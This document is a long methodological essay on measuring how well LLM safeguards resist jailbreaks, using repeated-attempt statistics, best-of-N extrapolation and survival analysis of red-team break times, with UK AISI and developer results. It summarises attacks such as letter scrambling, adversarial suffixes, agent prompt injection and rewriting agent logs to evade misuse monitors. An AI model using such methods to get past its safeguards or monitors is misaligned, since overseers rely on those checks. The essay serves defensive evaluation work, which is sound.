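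This guardrail barely worked even on the first attempt, so repetition was not what defeated it. A simulated detector in the same study, with an assumed catch rate of 60%, shows the effect of the ceiling better. It lowered single-attempt success from 51% to 19%, a preventive power of 0.63, but after ten attempts the attacker succeeded 86.5% of the time and the power was only 0.13.

The ten-attempt estimates also depend on what the attacker does between attempts. With the most effective wording and no guardrail, Aljumaily and colleagues estimate a 99.6% chance that the model would obey at least once in ten attempts. If the attacker just resends the same prompt each time, the estimate drops to 93.6%, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again.

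### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Epidemiologists distinguish two ways a vaccine can be 90% effective. A leaky vaccine lowers everyone's risk of infection by 90% at each exposure. An all-or-nothing vaccine makes 90% of people completely immune and does nothing for the other 10%. After one exposure, the same number of people are infected with either vaccine. After many exposures, the leaky vaccine has failed for most people, while the all-or-nothing vaccine still protects 90%.

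The same difference came up in the dispute over whether the safeguard or the individual attacks have causal power. The table shows how it affects the results for a safeguard that stops 90% of single attempts when the baseline is 100%.

| Attempts per request | Preventive power if leaky | Preventive power if all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
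| 20 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.90 |

Each number in the leaky column is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of attempts. The safeguard stops 90% of attempts throughout, but an evaluator who saw only these falling numbers might think it was weakening.

Pooled success rates can't distinguish a leaky safeguard from an all-or-nothing one if both fail on 10% of attempts overall. If a red team makes 20 attempts at each of 100 requests, it will record about 200 successes in 2,000 attempts either way, but the successes will be spread differently. With a leaky safeguard, most requests succeed between one and four times, and about 12 never do. With an all-or-nothing safeguard, ten requests succeed all 20 times and the other 90 never do. Evaluators therefore need to publish results for each request as well as the total.

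A test that needs fewer attempts is to resend only the attacks that failed. If 90 of 100 failed the first time, about nine of those should succeed on the second try against a leaky safeguard, which gives every attack the same 10% chance each time. None should succeed against an all-or-nothing safeguard, which always stops the same attacks. A leaky safeguard would stop all 90 again less than once in 10,000 tests.

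Aljumaily and colleagues also ran real models on 13 agent tasks, with 156 attacks against each defence. One defence was a monitor, a separate program that allows only the tool calls that the user's task requires. On the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, attacks achieved their goal 7.7% of the time despite the monitor. Every success was on the same task, in which the attacker falsified a report that the agent was allowed to write. The researchers estimate that ten attempts would still succeed on only 8% of tasks. If the monitor instead failed at random on 7.7% of attempts at every task, the figure would be about 55%. Because the monitor's rules are fixed, it always allows or always blocks a given call, so one would expect it to protect a task either completely or not at all.

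The prompt guardrail did better on this model than on the smaller one, cutting success from 86% to 55%. Against the attack wording that worked best, the estimated success rate was 77% for one attempt, 83% for three and 85% for ten. If the protection were purely leaky, the rate would have been close to 100% by the tenth attempt. But the researchers calculated these figures from the success rate on each task, with at most 12 attacks per task. Their calculation treats a task on which the attack happened to fail every time as unbreakable, however many more attempts are made, so the guardrail may be leakier than it looks.

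Whether protection is all-or-nothing also depends on what the attacker repeats. If a filter recognises 90% of disguises, it will block those 90% however often attackers resend them. But an attacker who tries 20 different disguises, each with an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, will succeed about 88% of the time, the same rate as against a leaky filter that misses each attempt with a 10% chance.

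Developers can compensate for a safeguard that sometimes fails by limiting an attacker's attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a human reviewer who decides whether to approve an agent's risky actions. The reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones at first, but the rate falls as requests pile up. The attacker controlled the agent completely and, with no limit on requests, got a highly damaging action approved in every episode. Automatic refusal after eight requests lowered the attacker's success rate only to 98%, but a limit of two lowered it to 37% and a limit of one to 17%. Account bans could limit attempts in the same way, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

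### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Most safeguards probably lie between the two extremes. A model might comply with one request in a third of attempts, with another in one attempt out of 200, and with others almost never. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, called SABER. It uses the results of a small number of attempts to predict how many requests the model would comply with if an attacker made many more.

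SABER gives each request its own success rate, θ, and assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a shape that depends on two numbers, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have rates close to zero. A request with rate θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging that over the curve gives, for large N:

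share of requests broken ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

The constant C also depends only on α and β. It equals Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If every request had the same success rate, the share still unbroken would shrink exponentially. Here it shrinks much more slowly, because the easy requests break early and leave the hard ones.

The version that performed best in most of the tests starts from the share broken after n attempts, which the evaluator has measured, and extends it to N:

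share broken after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α

One of the attacks that Feng and colleagues tested scrambles the letters and capitals of a request at random. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it broke 83.3% of requests within 200 attempts, and the fitted α was 0.37. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is therefore:

1 − 0.167 × (200/1,000)^0.37 ≈ 0.91

The measured figure was 92.6%. According to the fitted curve, a single attempt succeeds about 15% of the time on average. If every request had that rate, almost all of them would have had at least one success within 100 attempts, but a sixth had none in 200.

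Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set. Two AI judges scored the answers, which made 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The researchers made 10,000 attempts at every request to measure the true success rate for 1,000 attempts, then predicted that rate from 100 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.

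The baseline method estimates each request's success rate, p, from the sample and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is inaccurate when successes are rare. A request that succeeds on 0.5% of tries has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, in which case the baseline method estimates its success rate as zero. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is more than 99%. SABER avoids much of this error by fitting the counts for all requests together, so it treats a request with no successes as probably having a low success rate rather than a rate of zero.

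An attack that does better on the first attempt can do worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a program trained to add text that gets past refusals, beat the letter-scrambling attack on the first attempt. By 15 attempts, scrambling was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM's results were closer to all-or-nothing, as it worked easily on some requests and hardly at all on others. A red team that chose its attacks by first-attempt success would have dropped scrambling, the more dangerous of the two for this model.

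How evaluators divide their attempts among requests affects the accuracy of the estimate. Feng and colleagues calculated that, with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Making more attempts at each of fewer requests gave less information about how widely the rates vary.

SABER has several weaknesses as a tool for testing strong safeguards:

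- Its Beta curve allows no request to have a success rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request will break eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable requests. Estimating that share is difficult because a request that breaks once in a million attempts looks the same in a sample of 100.
- Three of the 12 combinations did not pass a test of whether the Beta curve fits, apparently because too many requests were near 0% or 100%. One of the three also had the largest prediction error, about six points.
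- It assumes that attempts don't affect one another. Human testers learn from failures, which raises their chances, and a ban after the fifth suspicious message lowers them to zero.
- It needs some successes to work from. If all attempts fail, the data can't determine α, and the evaluator is back to the rule of three.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly marks 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, will record at least one false success for 99% of requests after 1,000 attempts. The test of SABER could not reveal this problem because the predictions and the "true" rates were both based on the same judge's decisions. For the scrambling attack on Llama, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other, a difference much larger than SABER's average error.

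Feng and colleagues tested two models, neither of them among the most expensive frontier models, and ran no classifiers around them. They checked predictions only up to 1,000 attempts. An extrapolation to a million attempts against a layered system would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve near zero, and a sample of 100 attempts per request provides little information about that shape.

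### Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard

Developers can solve the same equation for the number of attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that the scrambling attack on Llama would break 95% of requests within 466 attempts. The true number was 484. The least accurate of their three such predictions was 382 attempts, when the true number was 320. Developers could use the number of attempts to compare two safeguards that both eventually fail.

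For human testers, time until the first success is a more natural measure. Medical researchers analyse such data with survival analysis, which they developed for questions such as how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here the "event" is a tester's first successful attack. Consider two safeguards, A and B, each attacked by six different testers of similar skill who may spend up to 40 hours:

| Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
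|---|---|
| succeeded after 1 hour | succeeded after 6 hours |
| succeeded after 2 hours | gave up after 10 hours |
| succeeded after 3 hours | succeeded after 15 hours |
| succeeded after 5 hours | succeeded after 30 hours |
| succeeded after 8 hours | ran out of time at 40 hours |
| succeeded after 10 hours | ran out of time at 40 hours |

Both teams broke the safeguard they attacked, so A and B would get the same result if we recorded only whether each team succeeded. The times are clearly different, but three of B's testers have no time to first success. Statisticians call these results censored because the testers had not succeeded when observation stopped. Leaving them out would give B an average of 17 hours, which is too low because it excludes the testers the safeguard held off longest. Counting them as successes when they stopped gives 23.5 hours, which is also too low.

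A survival curve, which gives the estimated share of testers who have not yet succeeded at each time, uses all six results. The standard method, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the curve at each success by the share of remaining testers who were still unsuccessful. For B:

- At 6 hours, one of six testers succeeds, so the curve falls to 5/6, or 83%.
- At 15 hours, four testers remain because one gave up at 10, and one succeeds. The curve falls to 83% × 3/4, or 62.5%.
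- At 30 hours, one of the three remaining testers succeeds, and the curve falls to 62.5% × 2/3, or about 42%.

The median is the time at which the curve falls to 50% or below. It is 30 hours for B and 3 hours for A.

The hazard is the rate of success among testers who are still trying. If it is constant, it can be estimated by dividing the number of successes by the total hours worked. This gives 6/29, or 0.21 per hour, for A and 3/141, or 0.021 per hour, for B. The hazard ratio is about 0.10, so in any hour a tester still working on B is about a tenth as likely to succeed as one still working on A. With so few successes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.4.

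One minus the hazard ratio, which is 0.90 here, is the time-based counterpart of preventive power, with A replacing the unprotected model as the baseline. Vaccine trials often report efficacy this way. If B's added protection over A is leaky, this figure stays at 0.90 however long the testers work, while the difference between the shares of testers who break A and B shrinks as both shares approach 100%. If B's protection is closer to all-or-nothing, its survival curve will level off and the hazard ratio will fall over time. A single ratio would then be misleading, so the evaluator should publish the curves.

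The helpful-only model is of little use as a comparison here. It complies with the first request, so its "break time" is only the seconds the tester takes to type. Dividing the hours needed to break a safeguard by those seconds gives a large ratio that depends mostly on typing time. Evaluators do better to report how long the safeguard took to break, or to compare one safeguard with another.

Survival analysis assumes that testers who stop early would have been as likely to break the safeguard as those who carried on. Bounty hunters may violate this assumption by quitting when they run out of ideas. The testers who remain are then more likely to succeed, so the survival curve makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. Paying testers for a fixed number of hours, whatever their results, reduces the problem.

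Effort can also be measured in queries or money instead of hours. Queries suit automated attacks better and can show whether account monitoring would have had time to react. Money allows staff time and computing costs to be added together, although the total changes with wages and chip prices. Developers should also separate the effort a test consumed from the effort a success required. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) of automated search for universal jailbreaks, but that total does not show how many hours passed before the first success.

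### Break times from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, has published the best-known break times. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. On a pass-or-fail measure, every safeguard failed, and preventive power against these testers was close to zero.

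The time needed to break the safeguards varied widely. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. According to UK AISI, several companies had meanwhile added layers of protection such as real-time monitoring, and were finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

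The factor of 40 compares two somewhat different tasks. The seven hours include inventing a new attack, while the 10 minutes cover only finding and applying one that was already public. Leaving out the time someone must have spent inventing the public attack inflates the ratio. On the other hand, the testers had probably improved during the six months, and the ratio would have been larger if their skill had stayed the same. The later system was clearly harder to break, but the ratio is a poor estimate of how much stronger the safeguards became.

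In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's results, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". He reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single break time for a whole model would therefore mean little unless the category of request were also reported.

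Davies attributes the longer times to companies' investment in defences, not to more intelligent models. Data from a public attack competition support this view: models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error in the version it provided prevented the Institute from checking the final setup. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and the Institute has no corresponding figure for the ones OpenAI launched.

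The seven hours in the earlier test were for biology and the six in this one were for cybersecurity, so the difference also doesn't show that safeguards became slightly weaker. Developers have to allow more requests in cybersecurity because many have legitimate uses.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and reports that the flagship version's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the system card also reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Both claims can be true, because a safeguard can block ten times as much ordinary misuse without taking an expert ten times as long to break. Developers therefore need to measure both how much misuse a safeguard blocks and how long an expert takes to break it.

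### How far to trust a break time

The comparison between 10 minutes and seven hours rests on one published time for each system. If each tester had a constant chance of success per hour, a single break time would be a very noisy measure of the average. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two averages would then run from about 1.1 to more than 1,600, so the observed factor of about 40 barely rules out no difference. The Institute's experts know much more about the two systems than these two numbers, and the need for a new kind of attack is further evidence of improvement. But a developer who wanted to show a twofold gain from break times alone would need dozens of successful breaks of each system.

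Differences in skill can distort a survival curve. If half of the testers are experts who need five hours on average and the other half are novices who need 500, then after 20 hours 98% of the experts have succeeded but only 4% of the novices. The combined curve is nearly flat at about 49%, so the protection looks all-or-nothing, as if half of all attackers could never get past it, even though the safeguard is leaky for everyone. Separate results for each skill group would reveal the leakiness, as would a test long enough for more novices to succeed.

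Differences in testers' skill also make it hard to compare two safeguards attacked by different people. Evaluators can have each tester attack both safeguards in random order, so that a strong tester affects both results equally. This only partly solves the problem, because a trick learned on one safeguard may work on the other. The Institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer than its own expert to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it does not estimate how much longer.

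The time needed to break a safeguard can fall as attack tools improve, so older measurements go out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took seven hours to break by hand may take much less human time with such a tool, even if the safeguard is unchanged. To separate the effect of better tools from that of stronger safeguards, evaluators could keep an older system available and have the same team attack it again alongside each new one. If the old system's time drops from seven hours to one and the new system takes seven, the new safeguard is about seven times harder to break than the old one with current tools.

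The most serious limitation is that only the first attacker has to spend time developing the jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to develop, that is 420 minutes for a single request, but only about four minutes per request if the attacker uses it for 100. Another person who obtains it may need just a few minutes, as the Institute did when it used a public attack. Evaluators should therefore report the time to discover an attack separately from the time to apply it, ideally measuring the latter by giving the finished attack to a new tester and timing them.

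When jailbreaks are shared, the fastest attacker also matters more than the typical one. If each person needs 700 hours on average and has a constant chance of success per hour, 100 people working separately will find the first jailbreak after about seven hours on average. A small team's median time is a poor guide to when that first success will come unless the evaluator also knows how many people are trying.

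Developers can stop attackers from reusing a jailbreak by fixing the flaw it exploits, and OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests for jailbreaks that people report. After each fix, the red team can time how long it takes to find another universal jailbreak. If successive ones take 7, 15 and 40 hours, attackers are running out of easy methods, whereas times of 7, 6 and 8 hours mean the developer has fixed individual flaws without making the next one harder to find.

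## Which assumptions do red-team conditions break?

The formula for preventive power, 1 − g/b, assumes that the two arms differ only in the safeguard and that the safeguard stops every kind of attack equally well. The confidence intervals also assume independent attempts. Red teams break all these assumptions, sometimes deliberately, because a good tester learns from failures and passes on what works. The resulting errors can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is, so an evaluator can't correct for them with a single margin of safety.

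### The same attacks in both arms

A tester can get an answer from a helpful-only model with a plain request, but a tester who faces a safeguard will keep changing the prompt until something works. The two arms therefore receive different attacks unless the evaluator prevents it.

The simplest remedy is to replay a fixed set of attacks. *COHORT* (2026), which tests defences for computer networks, runs the same scripted attack on an emulated network before and after a defensive change. It subtracts the share of attack steps that succeed after the change from the share that succeed before it, so a negative result means the change helped the attacker. Replay makes the arms comparable, but nobody designed the replayed attacks for the new safeguard, so the estimated power is too high for attackers who adapt. *STACK* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safeguard pipeline let through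 no standard attacks but 71% of attacks designed for it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one research team that got past 12 published defences and another that got past all eight it tried.

Letting an adversary edit recorded attacks is only a partial solution. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on stored records of what AI agents did. An adversary model had five tries, with feedback, to rewrite each record so that the monitor would miss the harm but the harm would remain. It succeeded on at most 5 of 40 records. The success rate for live attackers is probably higher, because they could also make the agent carry out the task differently, while this adversary could only change the record of actions already taken.

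Once testers adapt their attacks, the evaluator has to decide which baseline to use. Suppose the testers write one adapted prompt for each of 100 requests, and 20 of the prompts work against the safeguard. The evaluator then sends the same 100 prompts to the helpful-only model, where only 50 succeed because the disguises garble many of the questions. There are now two reasonable estimates:

- For these prompts, preventive power is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. The safeguard stopped 60% of the adapted prompts that would have worked on an unprotected model.
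- For the attackers' goals, it is 1 − 0.20/1, or 0.80. Without the safeguard nobody would have needed a disguise, and plain requests succeed every time.

The second estimate is higher because it includes the benefit of forcing attackers to garble their own questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model should count that benefit, but an engineer who wants to know how much a classifier catches needs the first estimate. Evaluators who test only the guarded arm and assume a baseline of 100% are calculating the second estimate.

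Alotaibi and Ahmed make a similar distinction for safeguards with several layers. Optimising separate prompts against each layer shows which harmful requests attackers can get past it. Sending identical prompts to every layer shows whether the layers fail together, and attacking the assembled system shows what the developer will face after release. None of these results can replace another. For example, a fluent prompt may pass a filter for odd-looking text, but its fluency gives it no advantage against a classifier that detects dangerous meaning.

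Adaptation can also turn a dangerous question into a harmless one, and getting an answer to the harmless one shouldn't count as a successful attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about monitors that read a model's internal activity, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the monitor misses it and an AI judge rates the answer at least as harmful as one from a helpful-only model. This is stricter than Anthropic's bounty, which required only half of the helpful-only score.

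But the rule doesn't guarantee a baseline of 100%. If the helpful-only model answered the same question twice, chance could make the second answer slightly less harmful than the first about half the time. With a guarded rate of 10%, a true baseline of 50% would lower the estimated power from 0.90 to 0.80. The evaluator can check for this by having the judge compare two answers from the helpful-only model.

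### Naive and expert attackers

Preventive power is a single number only if the safeguard's chance of stopping an attack doesn't depend on what makes the attack work. A safeguard that catches clumsy attempts and misses skilled ones breaks this assumption. Suppose it stops 99% of naive attempts and 20% of expert ones, and that both kinds always succeed without it. If 90% of the red team's attempts are naive, the measured power is:

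0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.91

If only 10% are naive, it is:

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28

Both tests use the same safeguard, and each number is correct for the attempts that produced it. In the first test, experts made a tenth of the attempts but had about 90% of the successes. An evaluator who looked only at the 0.91 would miss that the safeguard hardly hinders experts.

The mix of attempts complicates the result further when the baseline is below 100%, because only attacks that would have succeeded without the safeguard count towards preventive power. Suppose a developer puts the safeguard on a less capable model, which gives naive users a useful answer only half of the time even when unprotected. With 90% naive attempts, the baseline is now 55% and the guarded rate about 8.5%, so the power falls from 0.91 to 0.85. The safeguard still stops 99% of one group's attacks and 20% of the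 other's, but the naive group now makes up a smaller share of the attacks that would have worked. A saturated baseline avoids this problem because every attempt has the same weight.

Glymour considers preventive causes that interfere with some causes of an effect but not others. His networks represent them by attaching the preventive influence to the particular causes it blocks. An evaluator would therefore estimate a separate power for each kind of attack. Glymour also shows that when a hidden preventer blocks only one of two causes, the power of the other can still be measured. So even if an unnoticed filter stops one type of jailbreak, the red team's estimates for the types the filter doesn't stop can still be sound.

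Testing with specialists underestimates how well safeguards stop ordinary users, while testing with beginners or a list of old prompts overestimates how well they stop specialists. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting results for each group separately, so that readers can weight them by the mix of users they expect.

They should also recruit more experts than a realistic mix would contain. If 10 of 100 attempts come from experts and 8 of those succeed, the 95% interval for the experts' success rate is 44% to 97%, so the safeguard's power against them could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. With 100 expert attempts and the same success rate, the interval would be about 71% to 87%.

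### Retries, shared methods and stopping rules

Testers often stop working on a request once they have broken the safeguard, which distorts the success rate if the evaluator averages the testers' individual rates. Suppose every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and each tester continues until the first success. A tester who succeeds immediately records a rate of 100%, while one who needs 20 attempts records 5%. Across many testers, these rates average about 26%, so preventive power appears to be 0.74 instead of 0.90.

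Dividing all successes by all attempts removes most of this error. Subtracting one from both totals before dividing removes the rest, as long as every tester kept trying until they succeeded.

Early stopping also hides how much harmful content an attacker could get. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears. After a single success, the evaluator doesn't know whether the same method would have worked on the other requests in the test. Making a fixed number of attempts at each request, even after the first success, would give a better estimate of the success rate and show how widely a method works.

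A safeguard can look better than it is if the developer stops testing after the first clean round, meaning one in which no attack succeeds. Suppose a safeguard lets through 2% of attacks, and the developer tests it in rounds of 100 independent attempts. After each round with a success, the developer applies a patch that happens to make no difference and tests again. Each round has a 13% chance of being clean, so getting a clean one will take between seven and eight rounds on average. A report of only the last round would show no successes in 100 attempts, while the combined results would show a success rate near 2%. The developer should therefore report every round and the patches applied between them.

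When testers share methods, one discovery can produce many successes. If one tester finds a jailbreak and nine colleagues copy it, the ten successes make the safeguard look weaker than it would against people working alone. They also make the confidence interval too narrow, because they reflect only one discovery. But if real attackers exchange methods, banning sharing would make the safeguard look too strong. Evaluators could separate discovery from reuse by keeping testers apart at first and then letting them share.

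Some of what looks like adaptation is only retrying. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents connected to business software, separates the two by running the same 96 scenarios in three ways, with the same target and judge:

- the attacker makes one attempt
- the attacker sends that same first attempt three times
- the attacker makes three attempts and rewrites the second and third using the judge's feedback.

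The difference between the first two success rates is the effect of retrying, and the difference between the last two is the effect of adapting. In the Gemini tests, an automated attacker that revised its attacks over several rounds did no better than one that just repeated the first step. Human experts probably learn more from feedback. Davies reports that over two years of testing, the UK AI Security Institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods every time the defenders made progress.

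### Is the safeguard the only difference?

A developer can switch off a separate classifier without changing the model, so comparing results with and without it isolates the classifier's effect. Refusal training alters the model itself, so testing it requires a second model, and helpful-only training may have changed more than that model's willingness to answer. The slightly lower protein-prediction score of OpenAI's helpful-only Astra suggests that this training might damage a model's knowledge. If it does, the baseline will be too low and the formula will understate the effect of refusal training.

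A baseline near 100% limits that error, because an undamaged model couldn't score much higher. The baseline can also be too high, because a developer who trains the helpful-only model on worked examples of harmful tasks may teach it skills that the ordinary model lacks. Evaluators can check for either problem by giving both models difficult but harmless questions from the same field, which neither should refuse.

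Using a different model as the control is much worse. *ACEA* (2026) describes contests in which AI systems attack and defend several target models. With the same weak defence in place, the attacker never succeeded against one target but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against another. The choice of target mattered more than the choice of defence. Telling a model to be permissive also didn't make it helpful-only. Against one target, attacks succeeded 10% of the time under the most permissive instruction and 13% with no such instruction.

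The guarded arm may also lack some of the safeguards real users would face. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep the user out of the system, and those that maintain the other two over time. Red teams mainly test the first kind. Evaluators often switch off account bans because a tester who keeps getting banned has less time to look for jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing everything together is often impractical, and suggests testing the parts separately and combining the results.

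*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could account for bans. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned but lets them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then adds that time for each ban. For example, if a tester needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and would have been banned four times, and opening each new account takes three hours, the adjusted time is 19 hours. Reporting only the seven hours would understate the protection. Experts still have to estimate the effect of illegal ways to obtain accounts, which the testers can't try.

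Patches present a similar problem. If a developer updates its safeguards once a day, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through an entire list of requests before the next update, while a real attacker on a long project might be able to use only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues suggest that during the test, the developer should also update the safeguards whenever a tester has obtained as many answers as an attacker could use in a day. If the red team rarely finds a jailbreak, the developer can make several variants of one and give them to different testers to measure more reliably how well patching works.

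The combined result is still an approximation. Alotaibi and Ahmed used tests of single layers to predict that their seven-layer system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers elicit the harm, how the judge scores it, which attackers the test represents and how the evaluator samples. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues describe two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates.

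They call the first condition conceptual coherence. Each measured rate estimates an underlying quantity, and it must make sense to compare the two quantities. As they point out, no medical researcher would compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however large the trial. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure what it is supposed to measure.

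One of their examples of incoherence is a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an established one. The researchers generated one answer per request for the established attack, but 392 answers per request under 49 settings for the new one, keeping the answer that a scoring model rated highest. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

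Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the new method's advantage came from repetition. They generated 49 answers to each of the same 100 harmful requests under every setting, including some that made the model's choice of words more random than in the original study. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose considerably as the settings became more random, even though the chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20% under nearly all of them.

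These results are compatible because greater randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the single-answer rate, but over 49 attempts the small chances added up, so more requests succeeded at least once.

In another experiment, the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 plainly worded requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported that 31% of the same requests succeeded on the same model in a single attempt. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. A researcher who claims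 that a jailbreak works should therefore compare it with the same number of attempts using plain requests.

An evaluator of a safeguard can make the same mistake by comparing the success rate of a single attempt without the safeguard to the chance of at least one success in many attempts with it. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time without the safeguard and 8% with it, and all attempts are independent. In ten attempts against the safeguard, the chance of at least one success is 56.6%. Dividing this by the one-attempt baseline gives a preventive power of 1 − 0.566/0.50, or −0.13, which would mean the safeguard helped attackers. The ten-attempt baseline is 99.9%, so the correct ten-attempt power is 0.43.

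An evaluator can compare a best-of-many red-team result with a one-attempt baseline if that baseline is 100%. A request that always succeeds on the first attempt also succeeds at least once in ten or a thousand attempts, so the one-attempt and best-of-many baselines are equal. The evaluator must still report the result as preventive power over the number of attempts the red team made.

A comparison can be coherent and still lack validity, for example if the list of harmful requests contains harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from the earlier jailbreak study. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, answering two would be clearly acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. Suppose 10 of the 100 requests in a safeguard test are harmless, and the judge counts any answer as a success. A safeguard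 that stops 92% of the harmful requests and correctly allows all the harmless ones will have a guarded rate of 17.2%, so its estimated power will be 0.83. The judge's errors also threaten validity, particularly if they differ between the two arms.

### Can a worst-case red team give a safe bound?

Developers could reply that they need only an upper limit on the guarded rate, not an unbiased estimate. If the testers have more skill, time and information than real attackers, real attackers should succeed less often. The developer can then rely on the red team's result as that limit, even though the red team broke several statistical assumptions.

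This is a good argument when its conditions hold. Clymer and colleagues set them out for a developer whose main concern is novices:

- The testers are more competent on average than those novices, have at least the same resources, and can use any jailbreak that a novice could find or buy.
- They earn substantial bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer, which could give them a reason to let the model pass.
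- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use.
- The requests represent what the attackers would actually need.

Developers can also give testers more information than attackers would have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers internal documents, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Testers who know the correct answer to a request can also tell when the model is wrong and ask again, while a novice may not notice the error.

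Even under these conditions, the limit applies to the guarded rate but not necessarily to preventive power. Suppose experts succeed 100% of the time without a safeguard and 20% with it, while novices succeed 25% without it and 10% with it. The experts' guarded rate is a valid upper limit for the novices' guarded rate. But the safeguard's power is 0.80 against experts and only 0.60 against novices, perhaps because novices' vague questions look less suspicious. A developer who reported "at least 80% prevention" based on the expert test would therefore overstate how well the safeguard prevents misuse by novices.

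A small expert team can also miss a universal jailbreak that one of a much larger number of amateurs would find and share. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, with testers searching the internet for new jailbreaks as real attackers would.

Conservative tests also have drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. In the example with naive and expert attackers, a developer who tested only with experts would report a power of 0.20 for a safeguard that might stop 91% of actual attempts. Conservative bounds are also unsuitable for choosing between safeguards. A safeguard shown to stop at least 60% of attacks may be better than one shown to stop at least 70%, because its testers may have been more skilled.

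### Crossing attacks with safeguards

An evaluator can use both fixed and adaptive attacks by saving the attacks testers develop against each version of a system and running all of them on every version. Anthropic already gave the government testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop attacks on weaker versions and refine them for stronger ones. The table gives invented success rates for three versions of a model.

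| Attacks | No safeguards | Refusal training | Refusal training and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| Developed against refusal training | 95% | 60% | 6% |
| Developed against both safeguards | 80% | 45% | 25% |

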